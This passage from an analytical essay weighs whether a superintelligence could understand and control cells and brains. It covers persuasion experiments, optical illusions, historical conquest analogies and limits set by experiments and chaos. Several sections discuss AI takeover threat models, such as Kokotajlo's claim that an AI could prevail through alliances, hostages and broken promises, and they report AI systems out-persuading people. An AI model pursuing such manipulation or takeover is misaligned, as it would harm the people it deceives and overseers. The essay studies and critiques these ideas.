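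Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the brain is very different from a processor, and that the damage experiment could have been more informative with a task that used only one of the chip's functions. But the chip should have been easier to analyse in some ways, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the data on it were complete. Engineers do understand this chip, so the failure came from the methods. Some of what people don't understand about the brain may therefore require better analysis more than better data, which would favour a superintelligence that could think of better methods. The worm is evidence that better data matter too, because researchers could predict little from its wiring diagram until they added new measurements.

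The damage experiment also shows that people can learn to control a system before they can explain it. It produced a list of ways to stop one game without stopping another, although it did not reveal how the chip works. The list has limited use because Jonas and Kording doubt that the findings would carry over to other games.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) links understanding to control by defining reverse engineering in terms of the interventions that would give a circuit a desired behaviour. The paper uses Rice's theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, no general method can find these interventions for every circuit. It also shows that they can be found for some standard computing systems. The proof applies to a superintelligence as much as to people, but it does not establish whether a human brain is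 one of the hard cases.

### Illusions designed from knowledge of vision

Yudkowsky and Soares single out the brain partly because they think understanding it better has already given people new ways to affect it. For example, *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that researchers have used modern knowledge of vision to make optical illusions that nobody could have produced fifty years ago except by an unlikely accident.

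The curvature blindness illusion, published in 2017, consists of wavy lines that all have the same shape. Some look like smooth curves and others like zigzags, depending on where along the wave the line changes shade. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as carefully constructed from first principles.

Another is the "expanding hole", a still image of a dark patch that seems to grow as if the viewer were moving into it. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and collaborators reported that viewers' pupils widened when they looked at it, as they would on entering a dark place. Any dark target widens the pupils slightly, but the illusion widened them noticeably more. This is stronger evidence than a viewer's description of the image, because people do not normally control their pupils deliberately. But the effect is small and brief, and it involves only one reflex.

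The supplement's best example for the argument may be a set of colours that do not occur in nature. One theory of colour vision describes each colour sensation as a combination of activity levels in a few types of neuron. Light from ordinary objects produces only some of the possible combinations. The theory predicted that other combinations would give people colours they had almost certainly never seen, and researchers produced these colours by manipulating the light-sensitive cells in the eye. The "Eclipse of Titan" illusion similarly tires one type of cell, so that the viewer sees an unusually brilliant blue. Someone who knew only the colours of ordinary objects would not have thought to include these in a list of possible colours.

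What a person sees can depend on when an image appears as well as on the image itself. The supplement cites experiments in which an image became practically invisible if it flashed at a low point in a rhythm of the viewer's brain activity. A voluntary action, such as choosing to press a button, could reset the rhythm. An artist drawing illusions on paper would have had no reason to consider timing as a way to influence what people see.

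These examples are decent evidence that knowledge of the brain reveals ways to influence it that people had missed. But people also found illusions without such knowledge, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion of 1889, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The examples also do not show how many ways remain undiscovered, or that any of them would do much more than make a picture look strange.

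### Letting a model choose the stimulus

Researchers can use a model that predicts brain responses to score a huge number of images or sentences, then test the best ones. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to create images for particular sites in the visual cortex of monkeys. The images raised the activity of targeted neurons above the levels that natural images produced.

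Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They used a language model to choose sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses in the human language network, a group of brain areas that process language. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose brain scans had not been used to build the model. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle changes to images, designed to mislead image-recognition programs, also shifted people's judgements slightly in the same direction.

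In the earlier model of an agent choosing among many options, a good predictor of brain responses raises *r*, the accuracy of the agent's estimates. These experiments show that current models already have a useful *r* for some responses, but those responses are narrow. Making a visual neuron fire more does not determine what the monkey does, and a sentence that strongly activates the language network need not be convincing. Only the 2023 experiment measured a judgement, and the effect was small.

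### Persuasion through ordinary language

Persuasion affects a person's choices more directly and requires no knowledge of neurons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The four experiments, first reported in June 2026, involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI system. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each human group shifted agreement on average, compared with a non-political chat, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

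| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As part of their coaching, they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

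The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the limit cut the claims from about 37 to 12. Accuracy mattered little, because participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

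*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether AI systems are more persuasive when they adapt their messages to a particular person. One experiment found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments by Hackenburg's group found that personalisation added only a little.

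So far, AI has gained its advantage by using a familiar method on a larger scale. A forecaster could have predicted that AI would persuade people by giving them many facts quickly, and would have been uncertain only about the size of the effect. This does not rule out persuasive methods that nobody has thought of. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to use a strategy that earlier research had found effective, so the experiments were not designed to discover new ones.

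The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more. This is a large relative difference, but the decision had very low stakes.

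Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

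### From influence to control

Controlling a person would mean choosing an outcome in advance and reliably producing it in that individual. The persuasion experiments measured a much weaker effect, a change in the average across many people. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. Even with the AI systems, 52 percent did not change sides. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to talk with a stranger, and they could end the conversation after two exchanges.

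Reliable control may be difficult even in a very simple nervous system. When Randi and colleagues repeatedly activated the same neuron in a worm, the neurons downstream responded only some of the time. Their responses varied in size and timing, and sometimes a connection that had excited a neuron inhibited it instead. The researchers suspect that the worm's current state, its past experience and differences between individual worms all contributed. An agent could reduce this uncertainty by measuring the brain it wanted to influence, although chaos may limit how far ahead it could predict.

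A superintelligence could also try to influence the same person repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether many conversations would sustain or add to the effect of one, and an AI system that talked to someone every day would have many more chances than theirs did. The total influence could be much larger than any experiment has measured if each conversation added a little to the last, or smaller if people became used to the arguments.

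The experiments give a lower bound, in the sense used for the cell, on how far the brain can be influenced. AI systems can shift opinions on policy by about 13 points for a short time, and models can find stimuli that drive chosen neurons beyond their usual range. No comparable example shows that general control of a person is possible.

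## The historical analogies

Nobody has watched a superintelligence study a cell or a brain, so writers who expect its methods to surprise people argue partly from history. They describe a medieval householder looking at an air conditioner, Aztec warriors watching a Spanish ship, a general facing an army from a later century, and chimpanzees sharing a planet with humans. In each case, one side had options that the other could not have listed. But the weaker sides lacked different things, only some of which resemble what biologists lack today.

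### The air conditioner

Arbital illustrates strong cognitive uncontainability with the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead use a refrigerator simple enough for a blacksmith of a thousand years ago to build. The machine compresses air, which heats it, and tepid water running past the air carries the extra heat away. When the air expands again, it ends up colder than the water.

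If no heat escapes during compression, the absolute temperature of dry air rises by a factor of (*p₂*/*p₁*)^0.286, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the pressures before and after. Doubling the pressure of air at 20 °C heats it to about 84 °C. If water then cools the air back to 20 °C and the air expands to its original pressure, its temperature falls to about −33 °C. Leaks and friction would make a real machine less effective, but the blacksmith would still feel cold air coming out of a device made entirely from parts he understood.

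A small change to the design would ruin it. The air has to push against something, such as a piston, as it expands, and it hardly cools if it escapes through an open valve instead. A blacksmith who simplified the blueprint this way would not know what he had done wrong.

The example was invented to show that a person can read a correct plan and not see that it would work, and it does so convincingly. However, the blacksmith would stop doubting the plan the first time he ran the machine. Anyone who proposes a change to a brain, even a superintelligence, may need years to find out whether it worked.

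The example also leaves out designs that don't work. Around 1230 the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel that he thought would turn forever. A blacksmith shown that drawing and one of the refrigerator could not have told which machine would work. He would have been right to distrust both, since most machines that nobody can explain don't work. The refrigerator looks like a missed opportunity because we already know that it works.

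### The conquest of Mexico

Yudkowsky and Soares open the same chapter with an Aztec warrior on the coast as the first Spanish ship approaches. He worries that the strangers may be more dangerous than such a small group would normally be, and a friend tells him to explain exactly how so few people could win. If the warrior were an extraordinarily good guesser, he might say that the strangers will "point a long stick at us" and the Aztec warriors will fall over dead. The friend would think he was cheating at a game of make-believe.

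The story is an argument about standards of evidence. The friend won't worry until he hears a detailed account, but an accurate one would have sounded like fantasy to him, so by his own standard he would have rejected it. That argument seems right, but the story is much less accurate as an explanation of why the Aztecs lost.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares three campaigns from the early sixteenth century, including one led by Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean. He says in the essay that he is not a historian.

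| Commander | Own troops | Target | Plague or civil war among opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at landing, about 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire | Smallpox arrived during the war, and many subject peoples rebelled |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire | Both, before he arrived |
| Afonso, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Neither played a part |

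Guns contributed less than the parable suggests. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading several histories, Kokotajlo points out that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords and that their early firearms took two minutes to reload. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He still thinks technology was necessary for their victory, but far from overwhelming.

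Cortés relied heavily on local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors on his side, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army. The deciding battle was between two armies of broadly similar size, although the story usually pits 500 men against an empire of several million. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter cites *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to argue that the native peoples were never a single side, and that many were hostile to one another and already looking for allies against the strongest local power. The commenter adds that after the war the Spaniards ruled through local elites and took over the existing tribute system.

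It is harder to say how much disease contributed, because Kokotajlo's own timeline can support either side. Cortés had already gained allies, entered Tenochtitlan and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox swept through the region. But the inhabitants then drove him out with heavy losses, and he captured the city only after the epidemic. The disease killed his allies too, though the chaos may have hurt the empire more because it was trying to hold its subjects together. When readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need a time of disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books.

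Afonso's case is his best evidence for withdrawing it, because no plague or civil war helped the Portuguese, and some of their opponents had more cannons. But Afonso also attempted less than the other two, since he wanted to hold ports rather than overthrow empires, and he had more support from home.

Kokotajlo suspects that skill made up the difference. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better. The Spaniards and Portuguese had practised on the Canary Islands and along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while their opponents had never dealt with invaders from another continent.

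Kokotajlo concludes from the conquests that a modest lead in technology and strategy can be enough, and that an AI might not need any new physical technology to defeat people. On his account, the Aztecs lost mainly to methods they knew well, such as alliances, hostages and broken promises. If he is right, there is more reason to fear a moderately superior opponent. But the conquests then support the argument about unknown unknowns less than the parable does, because they give less reason to think that the opponent would rely on things nobody had imagined.

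*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of analogies for superintelligence, also argues from Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa that a small, "cognitively superior" system needs to seize only a few levers of power. But Pizarro and Atahualpa had the same kind of brain, so Pizarro was not cognitively superior in the sense that matters for superintelligence.

The Cortés analogy is also much weaker when applied to cells, because Cortés won by exploiting people's rivalries and expectations, which cells don't have. The refrigerator analogy is closer to the problem in biology, where the difficulty is finding out what a physical system will do.

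### An army or a scientist from a later century

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask the reader to imagine a military adviser in 1825 who learns that a portal to 2025 is about to open. The adviser cannot predict which weapons will come through but should expect to lose. Similarly, a person can predict that Stockfish will win a game of chess without being able to predict its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn about forecasts of strength. Someone in 1825 might compare gunpowder with the best explosives of the day and guess that future explosives could be ten times as powerful. They call this true in a way, but far short of predicting nuclear weapons. Burning a kilogram of gunpowder releases about 3 million joules, while splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion, or some 27 million times as much. No chemical explosive has ever released ten times as much energy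 per kilogram as gunpowder, so the guess would have been too high for chemical explosives and far too low for weapons based on physics unknown in 1825.

The portal example favours the visitors because their army arrives with weapons that already exist. A physicist who arrived in 1825 with only a good memory would have no reactor, no purified uranium and no industry that could supply either. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* similarly suggests that a person who travelled back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technologies they wanted could conceivably come to dominate the period. The technologies may account for most of that person's advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI in a data centre dropped into 10,000 BC might have difficulty affecting the world, but argue that an AI today would find people, factories and networks ready to use.

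*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the decade after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

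Their dated examples come mostly from engineering and war, but the same rule, under which ten years pass in one, also works for biology.

| Development | Actual year | Date in the compressed decade |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of penicillin | 1928 | Spring 1925 |
| Structure of DNA | 1953 | Autumn 1927 |
| First oral contraceptive approved in the US | 1960 | Summer 1928 |
| First genetically engineered bacteria | 1973 | Late 1929 |
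| DNA fingerprinting | 1984 | Late 1930 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Summer 1934 |

A well-read biologist in January 1925 could have listed some of these capabilities. Doctors already had a synthetic drug for syphilis, so a better drug against bacteria was an obvious hope, and at least one physiologist had proposed using hormones as a contraceptive. But DNA fingerprinting would not have been on the list, because nobody yet knew that DNA carries heredity.

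MacAskill and Moorhouse designed the exercise to show how badly institutions would cope with such a pace. If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, it would be as if technology had kept its old pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their main reason is that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans.

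They expect progress to be fastest where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computational biology, and slower where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. If the decade compressed every field equally, a trial that follows patients for five years would have to finish in six months, but the biological processes it measures would not speed up. AlphaFold might therefore arrive on the compressed schedule while drugs designed with its help took longer.

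The exercise cannot show how far ahead of people a superintelligence would be, because the authors chose the size of the gap. They note that a century of progress in a decade may be an understatement, in which case the last thousand years would be a better comparison. The exercise shows readers what a century's lead looks like, but they need the separate argument about the growth of AI research to judge whether a century is the right figure.

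### Humans and chimpanzees

In the air conditioner, Aztec and time-travel examples, both sides are human. The comparison with chimpanzees is the only one of the four in which the stronger side is more intelligent. Bostrom uses a version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which attributes humanity's dominant position to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. If a small difference in brains made one species so much more powerful than its closest relatives, a large difference between AI and humans might create at least as large a gap in power.

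Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects that this picks out one step in a long process. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step, and that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what would happen if it compared to a human as an elephant does to a mouse.

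An elephant's brain weighs more than 10,000 times as much as a mouse's, while a human brain is only three or four times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Elephants do not dominate the savannah, so power does not simply follow brain size. Some of the difference between elephant and mouse brains reflects the elephant's much larger body. Davis also says that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals. This weakens his example a little, because nobody can say how much more intelligent an elephant is than a mouse, and it weakens Bostrom's for the same reason.

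MIRI replies that the advantages Bostrom has in mind, such as speed, are unlike the differences between mammals. Bostrom estimates that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had argued that greater speed only saves time, because a slower machine could do the same work if people were willing to wait. MIRI answers that saving that much time is what makes such a system powerful. It concedes that a discovery might first require building a huge particle accelerator, and that construction time would then matter more than speed of thought.

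This is a good answer to the elephant example, but it also weakens the analogy with chimpanzees. If the ways in which AI might surpass people have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains, then the gap between humans and chimpanzees is not much of a guide either.

It is also unclear which mental ability made humans powerful. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that the crucial change may have been in storing and passing on information rather than in general intelligence. One participant argues that humans of 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replies that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points have some merit. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only about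 the last 12,000, or 4 percent of that time. Its brain alone therefore did not produce medicine or genetics, though chimpanzees have never produced either.

A threshold would explain both the chimpanzee and elephant cases. Larger brains may have brought modest benefits until one species could keep what it learned and add to it. Knowledge then grew for thousands of years with little further change in the brain. This would answer Davis's objection about the earlier growth. But if the jump in power came from crossing a threshold, the comparison with chimpanzees provides no evidence of a second threshold above us. AI systems could share knowledge more efficiently than people do, since one copy can pass what it has learned directly to another. That could produce another jump, or only faster progress of the familiar kind.

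### Unknown laws, devices and intentions

The blacksmith did not know a law of nature, so he could read the blueprint and build the machine without understanding what it was for. The Aztec warrior had only never encountered a device, the gun, and anyone who has seen a gun fire knows roughly what to fear from the next one. The surprise had at least partly worn off within a few years of Pizarro's arrival, when an Inca army under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although it failed to retake the capital.

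Atahualpa misjudged what the Spanish intended when they invited him to a meeting and kidnapped him. A commenter under Kokotajlo's talk, citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, suggests that such a trick lay outside the Incas' frame of reference. Another objects that the Incas understood deception well and that European kings also walked into ambushes. The second commenter is more persuasive, because Atahualpa could have thought of kidnapping and judged it too unlikely to guard against, so it was not an unknown unknown.

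Only the blacksmith example fits the strong form of uncontainability, and biologists do not at first seem to be in the blacksmith's position. Yudkowsky and Soares compare biology to chess, because physicists know the rules governing living matter but cannot work out their consequences.

But the law behind the refrigerator follows from ordinary mechanics applied to enormous numbers of molecules, so it is not fundamental, and a person could know the mechanics without suspecting the law. Rules about how a brain stores a memory might likewise follow from chemistry that biologists already know. In this respect the analogy is better than the accompanying comparison with chess suggests. However, biology may not contain rules as simple as the one for gases, because a gene can have different effects in two cells of the same body, whereas a single equation covers the air in every refrigerator.

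### Where the stronger side got its advantage

The people who could send a refrigerator back in time inherited its principle from centuries of experiments with pumps, gases and steam engines, rather than working it out by thinking hard. The Spaniards inherited steel and ocean-going ships, and the army of 2025 would bring the products of an industrial economy.

On its first day, a superintelligence would have read more of what humans have recorded than any person has, but it would have no experimental results from the future. The closer medieval parallel is an extraordinarily intelligent eleventh-century blacksmith with no blueprint. He might have invented the refrigerator. People in South-East Asia made fire pistons, which light tinder by compressing air very quickly, apparently without any theory of gases. A sufficiently curious blacksmith could have noticed that compressing air heats it,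 wondered whether letting it expand would cool it, and tested the idea in an afternoon.

That possibility supports premise 4, that a superintelligence could learn enough to use the options in biology and the brain. But the blacksmith's experiment was cheap and quick, and its result was easy to interpret. Nobody knows how many of the missing rules in biology could be found with experiments like that. The historical cases can't help us estimate this, because they begin after the stronger side has finished learning.

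### The cases that writers leave out

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer lengthy parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is fair if the analogies are supposed to show what usually happens, because a writer who can choose from many encounters will find suitable ones even if they are uncommon. If the better-equipped side had a 20 percent chance of success in each of 30 independent encounters, there would be a 96 percent chance of at least three successes to write about.

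Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar conquests had happened elsewhere at around the same time, and found Afonso on the morning he began writing. The Spaniards also conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca. Still, the three campaigns came from neighbouring countries within about 30 years, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

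When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. If he is right, two expeditions out of 8 to 14 conquered an empire, a success rate of 14 to 25 percent. This understates the chances of an expedition that reached an empire, since most of the others never found one, but those that starved on the way still count as failures.

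Juan Ponce de León, for example, met resistance and lost. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, he sailed to Florida with settlers, horses and the same kinds of weapons as Cortés. Local people attacked the colony and wounded him. The settlers left, and he died of the wound in Cuba.

In 1845 John Franklin and 128 men sailed to the Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage, with two British naval ships that had steam engines and about three years' food. Ice trapped the ships, and every man who stayed with the expedition died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. Franklin's officers knew more physics and geography than the Inuit did, but much less about how to eat and keep warm there. Similarly, someone can know a lot of general science and still lack the specific knowledge needed to work with a particular cell.

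The analogies still have some use. Gaps of this kind have occurred, and sensible people on the weaker side did not see what was coming. A single case is enough to refute the Aztec friend's assumption that a threat is not real if nobody can describe it in detail, and the refrigerator example refutes the idea that people would always recognise a workable plan.

The size of the next gap is harder to infer from these cases, because even a spectacular outcome does not reveal how large the winner's advantage was. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk would have guessed from a list of the Spaniards' equipment that they could defeat a force ten times their size, but they brought down empires about 10,000 times larger. Another replied that the ratio may mostly reflect the size of the empires. A conqueror who is just strong enough to win the first fight can use the gains to win the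 next. Similarly, the richest people in the world need not be a million times cleverer or luckier than everyone else.

A footnote in MIRI's reply to Davis describes a more modest kind of forecast. A Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago notices that writing preserves good ideas and that good ideas lead to better ones. He predicts that if writing spreads, knowledge will grow faster and faster and could greatly improve human life. He would have been right, and better informed than neighbours who expected nothing to change, but he could not have predicted how fast knowledge would grow or that penicillin would be one of the results.

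## Limits set by experiment, chaos and physics

Premise 4 is that a superintelligence could learn enough about biology and the brain to use the options there. This is easy to believe if most of the missing facts are as easy to discover as whether expanding air gets colder, which a blacksmith could have found out in an afternoon. But some experiments take years, and some events may be impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor is.

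### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) introduces the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worked in both biology and neuroscience.

Amodei names five things that can limit even a very intelligent system. Processes in the outside world take time, and an experiment often has to wait for the result of an earlier one. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions delay technologies that already work. Physical laws also set limits, such as the speed of light. Amodei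 expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not around physical laws.

Amodei considers speed, data and complexity the main limits in biology. Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and long-term studies of people take decades. Biologists have plenty of data, but much of it is ambiguous. His own measurements of proteins, for example, did not record which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been.

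Amodei nevertheless guesses that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He applies the same estimate to neuroscience, although he thinks copying a mind into software would probably take longer. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and runs as millions of copies.

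The estimate depends on his view that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

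The CRISPR example only partly supports him. In 2005 researchers found fragments of viral DNA in CRISPR sequences by comparing them with existing databases, so better thinking might have revealed this sooner. But turning CRISPR into a tool also required knowing how it cuts DNA, which laboratories had to work out by experiment.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, these views are consistent if discoveries take a minimum time. For example, if each discovery needs ten rounds of experiments in sequence, and each round takes six months, none could arrive in less than five years, but an AI system could work on thousands at once and finish them all in the fifth year.

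*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), economist Tyler Cowen's response, puts more weight on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints. These could greatly delay a new treatment, but they matter less for what a superintelligence *could* do, except where it needs people's permission or cooperation to run experiments.

### How much faster thinking would help

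In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to illustrate the delay caused by experiments. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but leaves the hour in the shop, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times faster.

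Let *p* be the share of a project's time that faster thinking can shorten, and let *s* be how many times faster the thinking becomes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for several values.

| *p* | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
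| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Instant thinking would only double the speed of a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. If nothing else changed, Amodei's tenfold speed-up would be possible only if thinking currently took up at least 90% of a project's time.

A fast mind could do a lot of thinking while it waited for cells to grow. The minimal cell doubles about every three hours, so growing one cell into a billion takes 30 doublings, or about 90 hours. In that time, a mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's could do about a century of human thinking. Starting with more cells would shorten the wait.

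### Learning more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the formula's assumption that a superintelligence would run the same experiments as people, with less thinking time between them. They suggest that a better mind could sometimes find the answer in old observations, or design a faster test that is just as reliable. It could run many cheap, unreliable tests in parallel, or test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards. It could also prepare for its ten best guesses and skip the test.

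If such methods make the experimental part of a project *q* times faster, the speed-up becomes

1/((1 − *p*)/*q* + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 1,000, a *q* of 10 raises the overall speed-up from 2 to about 20, and a *q* of 100 raises it to about 180. An agent that already thinks very fast therefore gains much more from raising *q* than from thinking even faster. Amodei also expects AI to design better experiments and run many in parallel, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how large *q* could become.

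The number of results an experiment can distinguish limits how much it can reveal. A test with two possible results can at best halve the number of explanations an agent is considering, if all are equally likely at the start. Finding the right one among a million therefore takes at least about 20 such tests on average. If each experiment had 1,000 distinguishable results, two could in principle be enough. A clever agent can choose tests that come close to these minimums, but to go below them it needs measurements that distinguish more results.

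Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years but finished two years early. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can speed up a slow step in research once they concentrate on it. But machines can read many pieces of DNA in parallel, and the project did not depend on slow biological processes such as ageing.

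Better ideas can also make clinical trials smaller. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect in standard deviations. Raising the effect from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore cuts each group from about 400 patients to 25. However, a drug meant to slow ageing might need decades of follow-up even if the trial were small. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will shorten that wait.

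Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that good thinkers can learn a lot from old data, and cite Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory did not, before observations of the 1919 solar eclipse supported it. In their view, careful thinkers could tell that Einstein was right without waiting for the eclipse. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous essay by a computer scientist, objects to stories in which a superintelligence draws impossible conclusions from almost no data.

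Einstein's case does not show that biology works the same way, because astronomers had measured the planets for centuries and the same few equations govern all of them. The worm's wiring diagram gives reason for caution about biology, since predictions of neural activity based on it were poor until researchers added measurements from living worms.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable AI models on what biologists knew before a certain date, then ask the models to predict the results of later experiments. If the better models predicted more and more of the results that had surprised experts, that would show that old data contains much that people had missed, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If the predictions stopped improving while the models kept getting better at other tasks, a lack of data would be the more likely limit.

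Laboratories could also measure *q* more directly by giving weaker and stronger models the same goal, such as a minimal cell that divides faster, and counting how many rounds of experiments each needed. The goal should require several discoveries in sequence, because a task that allows thousands of tests at once would hide the delays that concern Amodei.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether existing knowledge can replace new experiments. AlphaFold removed the need for a new experiment on each protein, but the minimal genome that the Venter Institute designed from existing knowledge did not work. Humans designed that genome, so its failure does not show whether a superintelligence would have succeeded with the same knowledge.

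Someone or something also has to carry out the experiments. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, access to AI models did not significantly raise the share of laboratory novices who completed a set of biology tasks. This suggests that advice may not make up for a lack of practical skill, although the trial used models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about newer ones. Trained staff would reduce this problem, as would robots like those in Adaptyv's automated laboratory.

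### Chaos and the limits of prediction

The weather would be hard to predict even with unlimited thinking time. Heninger and Johnson use this example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. They argue that some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that no agent can do them well. They consider a superintelligence that has any amount of computing power but must obey physical laws, so any limit on it would also apply to weaker systems.

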